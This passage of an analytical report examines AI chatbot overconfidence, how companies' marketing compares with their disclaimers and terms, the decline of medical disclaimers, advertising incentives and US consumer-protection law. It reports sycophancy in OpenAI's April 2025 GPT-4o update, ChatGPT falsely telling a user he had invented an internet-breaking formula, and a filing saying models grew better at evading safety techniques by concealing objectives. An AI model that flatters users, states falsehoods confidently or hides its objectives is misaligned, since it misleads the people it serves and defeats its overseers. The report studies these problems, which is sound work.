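Google said the study had "serious holes". Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether answers were correct, and people checked how accurate those judgments were. It used its own software to judge whether the links supported the answers. If a search produced no AI Overview, Oumi repeated it several times. Google may show no overview when its system is unsure, in which case repeating the search removes some of the caution that ordinary users benefit from.

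The New York Times article, which the Miami Herald republished, estimated that AI Overviews produce tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers an hour. This assumes that every search produces an overview and that real searches are as difficult as the test questions. Many people use Google only to find a website or check the weather, so the true number is probably much lower, though it could still be very large.

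Google puts the same notice under every overview, warning that AI responses may include mistakes. On the AUROC scale, it would score exactly 0.5.

### Difficult questions and short-lived products

Researchers choose difficult questions because, if every product answered nearly everything correctly, they would need thousands more questions to tell the products apart. The Carnegie Mellon researchers in Bittel's report asked about future football games and Academy Awards because such questions show whether a chatbot's confidence reflects its limits. But a score on difficult questions doesn't measure the error rate in ordinary use.

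Suppose a chatbot gets 30% of difficult questions wrong and 1% of easy ones. If 5% of a user's questions are difficult, that user would see an error rate of about 2.5%, while a lawyer whose questions are half difficult would see 15.5%. An advertisement based on the first figure would be accurate for most customers but mislead the lawyer, and one based on the lawyer's figure would be just as misleading for everyone else.

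Results also go out of date quickly. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, notes that such evaluations appear slowly while the products change fast, and that each one covers particular tools on particular tasks. Artificial Analysis can update its rankings faster because its AA-Omniscience test needs no human graders for each new model. When the test appeared in November 2025, most models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude Fable 5.2's scores in December 2026 imply that it was right about 87% of the time when it answered. The questions changed in between, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. However, the company tests models directly, and a chatbot's instructions, search tools and wording can all change what a customer sees.

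A gap between confidence and accuracy also does not show what caused it. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested are free to download, the legal tools depend on subscriptions, and Google earns most of its search revenue from advertising. Plainly worded errors appear in all three cases, so no single source of income can explain the pattern, though all the developers are commercial companies.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues come closer to identifying a cause by comparing their six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On average, this training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but widened the gap between the models' internal confidence and their accuracy by 13.1 points. Formatting the question as a chat widened the gap by another 2.7 points. Most of the overconfidence therefore came from a stage of development that companies control. Outsiders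 who test the finished models can't tell whether the developers accepted it because customers like confident answers, accepted it because their own tests rewarded only accuracy, or never measured it.

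## Marketing, warnings and terms of use compared

Outsiders rarely learn why a developer accepted an overconfident model, but they can read how the company describes it. Customers may see the same product described in an advertisement, an on-screen notice and a contract. Companies write advertisements to attract customers and contracts largely to protect themselves, so some difference is normal. Car makers, for example, show empty mountain roads in their advertisements and fill their manuals with warnings. With a chatbot, the difference matters more when customers see only the flattering description, or when none of the three helps them work out which answers to doubt.

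### Claims of expertise

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking with a PhD-level expert on any topic. OpenAI supported the claim with scores on standard tests of mathematics, programming and health. It also reported an internal comparison on tasks from more than 40 occupations, in which GPT-5 with extended reasoning matched or beat professionals roughly half the time. Two equally skilled professionals would each match or beat the other at least half the time, so the model was close to professional level on those tasks. But OpenAI had chosen the tasks, and they covered a narrower range than Altman's claim.

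OpenAI also published error rates in the model's system card, a technical document. On questions typical of ChatGPT use, with web search on, 4.8% of GPT-5's responses contained a major factual error when it reasoned at length, and 11.6% did when it answered quickly. The rates for two earlier models, o3 and GPT-4o, were above 20%. OpenAI therefore had good grounds to advertise progress, and it disclosed the remaining errors to anyone who looked for them. But most ChatGPT users are far more likely to have heard the comparison with a PhD than to have read these error rates.

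ChatGPT displayed a one-line notice that it can make mistakes, but its terms of use went further. According to ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'*, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI both tell users not to treat answers as the "sole source of truth or factual information" or as professional advice. Anthropic warns that Claude's answers "may not always be accurate".

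A company can call its model an expert and still warn that it makes mistakes, because experts make mistakes. The clause about professional advice is harder to reconcile with the advertising, because people consult tax or medical experts to get professional advice, and the contract rules out that use.

Two early launches combined promises with warnings. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, saying it could summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. Its website warned that language models can hallucinate. Users soon posted fluent articles on absurd subjects, such as the history of bears in space, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days. In February 2023 an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard showed it crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope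 had taken in 2004. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day, though investors were also worried about competition from Microsoft. Both errors were public and easy for specialists to check, unlike most answers a chatbot gives in private.

### "For entertainment purposes only"

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for a general chatbot and for assistants inside Word, Excel and its other office programs. In new terms of use for the chatbot, effective October 24, Microsoft (2025) began by welcoming users to "your personal AI companion". Further down, in a list of warnings, it stated that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice. Microsoft gave no warranty and made users solely responsible for the results of any task Copilot carried out for them.

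The rest of the document does not fit the entertainment label well. In the same revision, Microsoft added rules for shopping through Copilot, which people rarely do for entertainment, and for Copilot Actions, in which the assistant completes a series of steps on the user's behalf. The document also warns that answers may seem convincing when they are wrong and that users should check them before making decisions, which would be unnecessary if people used Copilot only for fun.

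The wording attracted wide attention in April 2026. The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot ‘entertainment only’ while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) contrasted the wording with Microsoft's promotion of Copilot as an indispensable AI co-worker, and reported that fewer than one in 30 eligible users was paying for Copilot. Such a small share gives Microsoft a strong reason to promote it harder.

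The contrast with the price was partly unfair. The $30 product appears to be Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant for office work, and the terms excluded Microsoft 365 Copilot apps unless a particular app stated otherwise. Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot "Entertainment Only" While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* explains that the entertainment clause applied only to individuals and that business customers had separate contracts. It also blames Microsoft for the confusion, because the document's title, "Microsoft Copilot Terms of Use", did not mention this limit. Households that subscribed to Microsoft 365 had a further licence, and the Copilot terms took priority where the two conflicted. These subscribers would have needed to compare both documents to work out whether the entertainment clause applied to a letter drafted with Copilot in Word.

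Microsoft told PCMag that the phrase was "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a companion to its search engine, Bing. It said that the wording no longer reflected how people used Copilot and that it would change it in the next update. ITPro's history of the terms supports only part of this explanation. Versions going back to 2023 described the services as being "for entertainment purposes", but the older sentence that ITPro quotes doesn't include the word "only". That word appears in the October 2025 version, which Microsoft had described as a rewrite to make the terms clearer and simpler, less than six months before it called the phrase "legacy language".

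Carelessness is a plausible explanation, since lawyers often keep old protective wording as a product changes. The episode is better evidence that nobody had compared the contract with the marketing than that Microsoft planned the contradiction. A customer who read both would have been equally confused either way.

It is unclear whether Microsoft has kept its promise. It revised its Services Agreement, a broader contract for its consumer products, effective September 30, 2026. The summary in Microsoft's *Updates* lists a new name for the Copilot section and a clarification of which versions of Copilot the agreement covers. It lists no change to the entertainment wording, which is in the separate Copilot terms.

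ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' contracts, quotes two relevant clauses from the September agreement. One forbids using Microsoft's AI services "without appropriate human oversight" to make decisions that could seriously affect someone's finances, job or legal position. This implies that such uses are acceptable if a person supervises them, which is very different from "entertainment purposes only". The other clause caps a customer's compensation for a loss at one month's fee, or $10 if the service is free. This is the reverse of Akerlof's guarantee, since it leaves nearly all of the risk with the buyer.

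### One app, two contracts

Microsoft relaunched Copilot while the question of its terms was still open. On August 18, 2026, it began moving people into an updated app that they can open with a personal account, a work account or both. The app keeps the two kinds of data separate and lets users switch between accounts. Someone can therefore ask the same question from each account, under the same brand name, and have different contractual protection each time. Hale (2026) reports in *Microsoft will now sell business Copilot without you needing a Microsoft 365* that in December Microsoft also began selling the business version to companies without a subscription to its office programs.

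The relaunch allows a fairer comparison than the one with the $30 price, because Microsoft (2026) published a document about Copilot for individuals the same day. In it, Microsoft promises to take users "from idea to finished work" and lists research, study, shopping and sending email among the intended uses. Further down, the same document warns that Copilot may fabricate content that sounds reasonable or misrepresent a reliable website, and advises users to review everything before acting on it. The warning is specific enough to be useful, but it also makes the promise of finished work look too generous, since someone still has to check the work.

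In the document, Microsoft is unusually open about how it judges success. It notes that developers often define an AI system's performance by accuracy, but argues that an assistant needs a more flexible definition because two people may disagree about how useful an answer is. Microsoft broadly takes performance to mean that "the application performs as users expect".

Judging performance by user satisfaction is reasonable for a poem or a birthday invitation. It is a problem for factual questions, because an invented sales figure in a spreadsheet lowers satisfaction only if somebody notices it. Advertising also affects what users expect. Satisfaction is not Microsoft's only test, since the company also measures several risks, including ungrounded content, meaning statements that the sources don't support.

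Organisations that buy AI products don't necessarily receive better information than consumers. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe an automatic translator that a 911 centre in Ohio adopted for emergency text messages. It was advertised as handling 55 languages, and residents in a promotional video said that people could now text 911 in their native language. The supplier had given the centre's staff no evaluation data.

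Court and Downing visited with two colleagues, who both had trouble when they tried the translator in Arabic and Nepali. The system was designed for Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, although most Nepali speakers in the area text in Latin letters. The dispatcher could see the original message and the translation, but the person asking for help saw no translation and no notice that a machine was involved. Court and colleagues accept that a long warning might cause delay in an emergency and call for research on this. The case shows how a figure such as 55 languages can lead people to assume a quality of service that nobody has measured, although a translator is not an expert adviser.

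### Medical disclaimers inside the answer

A chatbot can also put a warning in the answer itself, where a reader is less likely to miss it. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou measured how often models include such warnings in medical answers. They collected 500 questions that patients commonly type into search engines, and 1,500 medical images, split equally among mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. Between February and April 2025, they submitted each question three times to 17 models and each image three times to 14 models or model versions.

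The researchers counted a response as having a disclaimer only if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. "I am an AI" or "I am not qualified to give medical advice" would count, but a suggestion to consult a doctor would not, because it does not describe the model's limits.

Models released in 2022 included a disclaimer in 26.3% of their answers to the written questions. The share fell to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. These averages exaggerate how smooth the decline was, because each year has a different set of models. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. If the 2024 figure is a simple average of nine models, Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for more than six of the 7.5 percentage points. Comparisons within each company are more convincing, and they all show a decline.

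| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (2023): 16.5% | GPT-4.5 (2025): 0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024): 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025): 2.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (2024): 7.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025): 1.8% |
| xAI | Grok Beta (2023): 6% | Grok 3 (2025): 0% |

The result for images is less reliable. Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% for models from 2023 to 1.05% for those from 2025. But they also report that Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 2025, included disclaimers with 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Averaging its results with those of the other three models from that year gives about 10%, not 1%. Disclaimers on images became rarer in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but Google's model still included them often.

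GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to only 0.3% of its answers about medicines and their interactions, where a wrong dose can be dangerous, compared with 80.7% of its answers about mental health. Disclaimers matched the risk better in answers about images, where models added them significantly more often if the image showed signs of disease.

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) seems to contradict these findings. It examined 908 answers from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to 227 messages from real patients. Of these answers, 97% advised the patient to consult a medical professional, and fewer than 1% had neither a disclaimer nor a referral.

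Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, but Reis did, and it became Reis's main result. Reis recorded only the highest level each answer reached on a five-level scale, which runs from no warning, through a general disclaimer and conditional advice to see a doctor, up to an urgent referral. Grok 3, which appears in both studies, gave no disclaimers in Sharma's and gave explicit or urgent referrals in 89% of its answers in Reis's. The questions also differed, since every patient in Reis's sample had undiagnosed symptoms, whereas many of Sharma's questions asked about medicines or test results.

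All four models also gave stronger referrals as urgency rose. A doctor and a psychologist had rated 40 of the 227 messages as highly urgent, and Claude Sonnet 4 always responded to these with at least an explicit recommendation to see a doctor. However, GPT-4o also told most patients with minor complaints to see one. GPT-4o also rated all four models' answers, and for some models its ratings agreed only moderately with those of two doctors who checked a sample, so small differences between the models mean little.

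A disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" describes the source of the advice, whereas a referral such as "See a doctor if the pain gets worse" is something a competent nurse would say, and it may even make the rest of the answer sound more professional. Reis did not check whether the medical advice was accurate.

### Google's health summaries

In February 2026 the Guardian reported, in an article the Irish Examiner published as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, that Google's AI Overviews showed no disclaimer in the part of a health summary that people see first. People had to click "Show more" and go to the end of the longer text to find one. It was in a smaller, lighter font and said to consult a professional for medical advice and that AI responses may include mistakes.

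Google did not deny the notice's position or size. It said it was inaccurate to suggest that AI Overviews don't encourage people to seek medical advice, because the summaries themselves often recommend medical attention "when appropriate". Both accounts could be true, since the Guardian was describing disclaimers and Google was describing referrals. But Google had also said that AI Overviews would tell people when it was important to verify the information, and a recommendation to see a doctor does not do that.

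Sonali Sharma, who led the study of disclaimers, told the Guardian that a seemingly complete answer at the top of the page reassures people and discourages them from reading further. Gina Neff, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, blamed the design, saying Google had built AI Overviews for speed rather than accuracy. These are informed opinions, and the article gives no figures for how many people click "Show more" or act on a wrong summary. But anyone could check the placement, which Google chose. Google has since removed AI Overviews from some medical searches, which protects people from errors in those summaries more reliably than any notice.

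### Why disclaimers became rarer

Companies competing for users may be dropping disclaimers to win more trust, says Pat Pataranutaporn, the MIT researcher who helped run the experiment on trust in GPT-3's medical answers. O'Donnell quotes him in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* as arguing that people then worry less about false medical advice and use the product more.

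This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that people wanted a search engine less when it opened some answers with "I'm not sure". However, Pataranutaporn offers no company records or usage figures, and the argument doesn't easily explain the referrals. A company that cared only about keeping people in the chat would have good reason to stop sending them to a doctor, yet the four models in Reis's study recommended one almost every time. A company might keep the referrals to avoid blame if a patient came to harm. Competition also doesn't easily explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash kept disclaimers on two thirds of chest X-rays but on hardly any written answers.

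Better accuracy could also make disclaimers seem less necessary. Image models that made more accurate diagnoses gave fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The relationship was not statistically significant for chest X-rays alone or skin images alone. Newer models tend to be more accurate for many reasons, so accuracy could have risen while disclaimers declined without one causing the other. Sharma and colleagues add that even a very accurate model is no substitute for professional advice.

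Companies may have found that the disclaimers annoyed people. Someone who asks ten questions about a new prescription learns nothing from the tenth reminder that a chatbot is not a doctor. If raters preferred answers without the reminder, preference training would remove it. That could be an improvement if the reminder was useless, but companies would still have a commercial reason to want it gone, because annoyed users may leave. Neither study asked users or raters what they thought of disclaimers.

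The warnings may also have moved from the answers to the screen around them. Both studies sent their questions through the APIs that software developers use, so they could not capture a notice printed below a chat box. Microsoft says it reminds Copilot users of possible mistakes through the interface. A fixed notice takes up less of the answer, but it is the same for a question about a fatal drug interaction as for a film recommendation. Sharma and colleagues want stronger disclaimers for more serious questions and suggest that future research compare the same questions on the companies' websites. Whether stronger warnings would change what people do is a separate question.

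The May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o included a disclaimer with 11.7% of mammograms, the August version with 1.7%, and the November version with none. Competition and the model's diagnostic skill probably did not change that much in six months, so a specific change to its training seems the more likely immediate cause. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause because companies do not publish how they control such warnings.

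## Company records: revenue, engagement and design decisions

Companies rarely explain why a chatbot's manner changes between versions. OpenAI did so in detail in spring 2025, after it released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and withdrew it within days. Its explanation and later interviews with employees describe how the company weighed what users liked against what its testers thought.

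### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, recalls that this was controversial because researchers had cared whether a demonstration impressed people, not whether they kept using it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

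That month OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI thought these ratings were useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

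Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of a version employees called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to praise users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off" but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although the company's published rules discouraged the behavior and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

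OpenAI had to decide whether its testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had good test results. It wrote that it released the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". Anonymous OpenAI employees agree with this account.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and users immediately complained about the flattery. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and those updates included the restored version. OpenAI kept that version because restoring an even older one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

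In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help with flattery, which people tire of, but it would do less about confident errors that users never discover.

### Flattery and overconfidence

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. This differs from overconfidence and can even lead to opposite behaviour, since a sycophantic model may abandon a correct answer when the user doubts it, while an overconfident one would defend a wrong answer. For example, telling someone that a soggy cereal café "has potential" flatters them without confidently predicting success.

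Flattery and false claims presented as fact sometimes occur together. In 2025, ChatGPT falsely told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

Neither OpenAI's explanations nor the Times investigation reports how often HH hedged or how well its confidence matched its accuracy, so the case doesn't establish that the update made ChatGPT more overconfident. It does show that users' approval could change a model's manner through training and then outweigh testers' doubts when the company chose which version to release. If users also reward unjustified certainty, the same process could encourage it. That would probably draw fewer complaints than the flattery, which anyone could see, because users may never notice a confident error, as the two-product example illustrated.

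OpenAI admitted in its account that it had tests for hallucinations and deception but had used them "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". A version that hallucinated more than its predecessor could therefore have passed the formal safety checks. OpenAI promised to treat hallucination and reliability problems as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. The admission shows that OpenAI had an opportunity to put popularity ahead of accuracy, but not that anyone knowingly released a less accurate model because users preferred it.

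Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was a concern across the industry, not only at OpenAI, and that removing it fully would require developers to substantially change how they train models. Preference training can produce sycophancy wherever people rate answers, so a company's reliance on ratings is not by itself evidence of a commercial motive.

### Return visits after the withdrawal

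GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October, Altman was ready to let ChatGPT be friendlier again, saying the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems. Customers could choose personalities such as "candid" or "friendly".

That same month Turley declared a "Code Orange". Four employees said he told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by year's end.

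This is the strongest public evidence that a commercial goal influenced how OpenAI thought about ChatGPT's manner. But the reported concern was warmth, and nothing in the account suggests that managers wanted the model to hedge less. OpenAI had also accepted some loss of appeal when it made GPT-5 less agreeable.

Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said return visits show that users find ChatGPT useful, which is why the company pays attention to them. Return visits often do reflect usefulness, since few people return to a tool that keeps failing them, but they can't be used to tell whether the answers were correct or were wrong but convincing.

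OpenAI also had reason to know that heavy use was not always a good sign. With researchers at MIT, it had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more, so the result doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was referring to emotional dependence, which the company had debated as early as 2020, not to factual errors.

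### Advertising and the independence of answers

Altman once described advertising as a "last resort", according to Storyboard18, but OpenAI was planning it by late 2025. PPC Land reports that Altman's "code red" directive on December 2 put advertising and other projects on hold so that staff could improve ChatGPT's core functions. This delayed a new source of revenue, though a better product would also help OpenAI compete.

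After a short delay, OpenAI announced on January 16, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), that it would test advertisements for adults in the United States who used the free service or Go, an $8-a-month subscription. It promised that advertisements would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would put users' trust before revenue. It also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

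That promise is compatible with the goal in the October memo. Someone who opens ChatGPT for one minute and someone who talks to it for five hours each count as one daily active user, so a company can work hard to bring people back every day without maximising the time they spend.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on February 9. According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches advertisements to the topic of a conversation and to the user's past chats and responses to advertisements. It labels them as sponsored, separates them from the answer and keeps them away from the topics of health, mental health and politics. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", and by August it had launched advertising in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

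OpenAI gave no figures for those trust metrics and did not explain how it calculated them. Even a good trust metric would only measure how people felt about the answers, so it could miss changes in the answers themselves. In the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, critics object that users without access to the training process can't check whether a response subtly favours a product. The evidence for OpenAI's promise is therefore incomplete, but this doesn't show that the company has broken it.

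Anthropic, a rival developer, makes a case against advertising in chatbots in *Claude is a space to think*. It gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one that depends on advertising would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even advertisements kept separate from the assistant's replies encourage a company to increase how long people stay and how often they return, although the most useful conversation might be short. It adds that such incentives tend to grow once a company builds revenue targets around them.

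Anthropic's argument against advertising is also a form of marketing, and the company gives up less by refusing advertising than OpenAI would, because most of its income comes from businesses. Anthropic acknowledges trade-offs and says it would explain its reasons if it changed its mind. Its argument is also more about steering and engagement than certainty. Advertising could either encourage or discourage confident wording. A confident answer might end a conversation, while a hedged one might prompt another question and another chance to show an advertisement. But a shopper who feels sure is probably readier to buy, and OpenAI promotes ChatGPT to advertisers as a place where people make decisions.

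### Subscriptions, usage fees and contracts

A company's reasons to check an answer before sending it depend on how the company earns money. Suppose a customer asks 300 questions a month, each answer costs the company one cent in computing, and checking every answer triples that cost. The table uses invented prices to compare the company's monthly profit with and without checking, assuming the customer asks the same number of questions either way.

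| Source of income | Profit without checking | Profit with checking |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription of $10 | $7.00 | $1.00 |
| Advertising at 1.5 cents per question | $1.50 | −$4.50 |
| Usage fee of twice the computing cost | $3.00 | $9.00 |

With a flat subscription, checking pays for itself only if it makes subscribers stay more than seven times as long. If computing cost a tenth as much, they would need to stay only about 7% longer. Cheaper computing could therefore improve the reliability of consumer products more than a change of business model would.

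The usage fee looks best for accuracy, but in the example it triples the customer's bill from $6 to $18. Businesses that can measure the errors may gladly pay that, but other customers may choose a cheaper supplier.

Anthropic warns investors that customers can cut their usage faster than the company can get out of its computing commitments (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). That gives Anthropic a strong reason to satisfy buyers who notice mistakes. Its guidance for software developers recommends allowing a model to answer "I don't know", according to Axios. But the business that buys the model decides whether to follow that advice, and the people who read the answers may be that business's customers, who have no contract with Anthropic.

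Many companies earn several kinds of income from one model. Researchers could therefore test these predictions about incentives by asking the same questions through free, subscription and business accounts, then comparing the errors and hedges in the answers.

### What companies tell investors

A company in the United States must describe the main risks to its business in a filing called Form S-1 before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed one on October 26, 2026, and an amended version on November 2. The risk section took up 93 of the October filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills counts 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

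The most widely reported warnings concern dangerous AI, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Others relate more closely to reliability. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". Mills adds that Anthropic says its success depends on having the best models and accepts that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

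Anthropic's marketing emphasizes what the company aims for. *Public Comment re* (Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño, 2026), a submission to the US Federal Trade Commission from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes a statement that Anthropic trained Claude "to be safe, accurate, and secure". This does not contradict the filing, because a company can train a model to be accurate and only partly succeed. But investors have to read the filing to learn how uncertain Anthropic is about achieving parts of that aim.

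Anthropic gave its frankest warning about ordinary answers in its consumer terms of October 2025. ConductAtlas records that the company told users outputs may be materially inaccurate "even if they appear accurate because of their level of detail". The false 27% in Illingworth's summary fits this description almost exactly. The warning shows that Anthropic knew specific details could make errors convincing, but it does not show that the company had measured how many users were fooled.

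SpaceX, which owns xAI, filed an S-1 in May 2026. The Cato submission quotes the slogan "Grok is your truth-seeking AI companion", and MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports a warning about "misinformation or deceptive outputs". The warning concerned Grok's "Spicy" mode, so it conflicts with the slogan less than it first appears to. PC Gamer quotes the filing's description of such modes as more candid, direct or irreverent than usual. A user could easily take directness as a sign of honesty, so the warning would be more useful beside the button that turns the mode on than in a document for investors.

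Risk factors are poor evidence of what managers privately believe. The law requires companies to disclose risks, and Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies stock market listings, told CBS News that long lists are common. Mills calls Anthropic's filing unusually candid, while Mowshowitz thinks the company downplayed both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic expected some investors to see caution as an expense.

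Investors in Anthropic will have limited power over the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A company that the founders control holds 50.1% of the general voting power. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can choose a majority of the directors.

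Anthropic's computing commitments create financial pressure that a voting structure can't remove. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amended filing lists $895.4 billion of these commitments, about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The comparison is not a forecast, because the commitments fall due over time and Anthropic's revenue is growing, but it shows how much the company depends on further growth. That dependence gives Anthropic a strong motive to sell more, which could mean making Claude more reliable, making it sound more reliable, or both.

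### Reliability as a selling point

AI companies compete on accuracy. OpenAI promoted GPT-5 partly on its lower error rates, LexisNexis publicised a study that favoured its legal tool, and Amazon sells a filter for hallucinations. The Cato submission quotes OpenAI's statement that it is working to make AI "more useful and reliable" and a description of Claude as "providing information grounded in evidence". Inserra and colleagues regard such statements as aspirations too vague to test.

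This is evidence that companies have some commercial interest in accuracy. It is weaker evidence that they don't exaggerate, because a company that attracts customers by promising reliability can gain from overstating it, as with the legal research tools. A published error rate is more persuasive, particularly if the company reports where the model failed and keeps the figure public after a competitor does better.

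OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is good evidence of candour because it revealed that hallucination tests did not normally block a launch, which outsiders would have struggled to discover. The company had to say something after an embarrassing public failure, but it could have apologised for the flattery without revealing this. OpenAI also promised to explain known limitations even when it announced small updates.

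A company gives up more by holding back a product than by publishing a warning, so holding one back would be stronger evidence that it puts reliability first. OpenAI chose to release the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. Anthropic's Fable 5 became more cautious after its first release, but at the government's insistence. Inserra and colleagues write that the Trump administration blocked the model over security and safety concerns, and that Anthropic re-released it with filters that send some questions to less capable models. Anthropic accepted worse answers to those questions to keep dangerous information from users, not because the original answers sounded too certain.

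## United States consumer protection: from false accuracy claims to the 2026 policy proposal

Company records seldom show why a chatbot sounds so sure, but under American consumer law the reason often doesn't matter. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, and a company can break it without intending to mislead anyone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, has brought several cases against companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do. In July 2026 it proposed to treat some decisions about how companies build their models as deceptive too.

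### How the FTC decides that a claim is deceptive

The FTC has used the same basic test for deception since 1983. A company deceives consumers if its claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) point out in *Comments of Free Press* that the FTC does not have to prove that the claim actually deceived any particular customer.

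Advertisers also have a duty of substantiation: they must have reasonable evidence for a factual claim before they make it. A company that advertises 95% accuracy and only tests its product afterwards has broken the rule, even if the figure turns out to be right. The amount of evidence required depends partly on how much harm a false claim could do, how expensive the evidence is to collect, and what experts in the field would accept. A claim about a chatbot's medical answers therefore needs stronger support than a claim about its recipes.

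Advertisements can imply claims as well as state them. Kraft once advertised that each of its cheese slices was made from five ounces of milk. That was true, but processing removed about 30% of the milk's calcium, and the FTC found that the advertisements implied a slice had as much calcium as the milk. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1992. LexisNexis' promise of hallucination-free citations could likewise be literally true and still mislead.

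*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the FTC can rely on its own reading of an advertisement only when the implied claim is reasonably clear from the text itself. Otherwise it needs outside evidence of how consumers understand the wording, such as a survey. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to early 2021, also describes the exception for puffery, or exaggerated praise that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. For example, a café can advertise the best coffee in the world without a study to support the claim.

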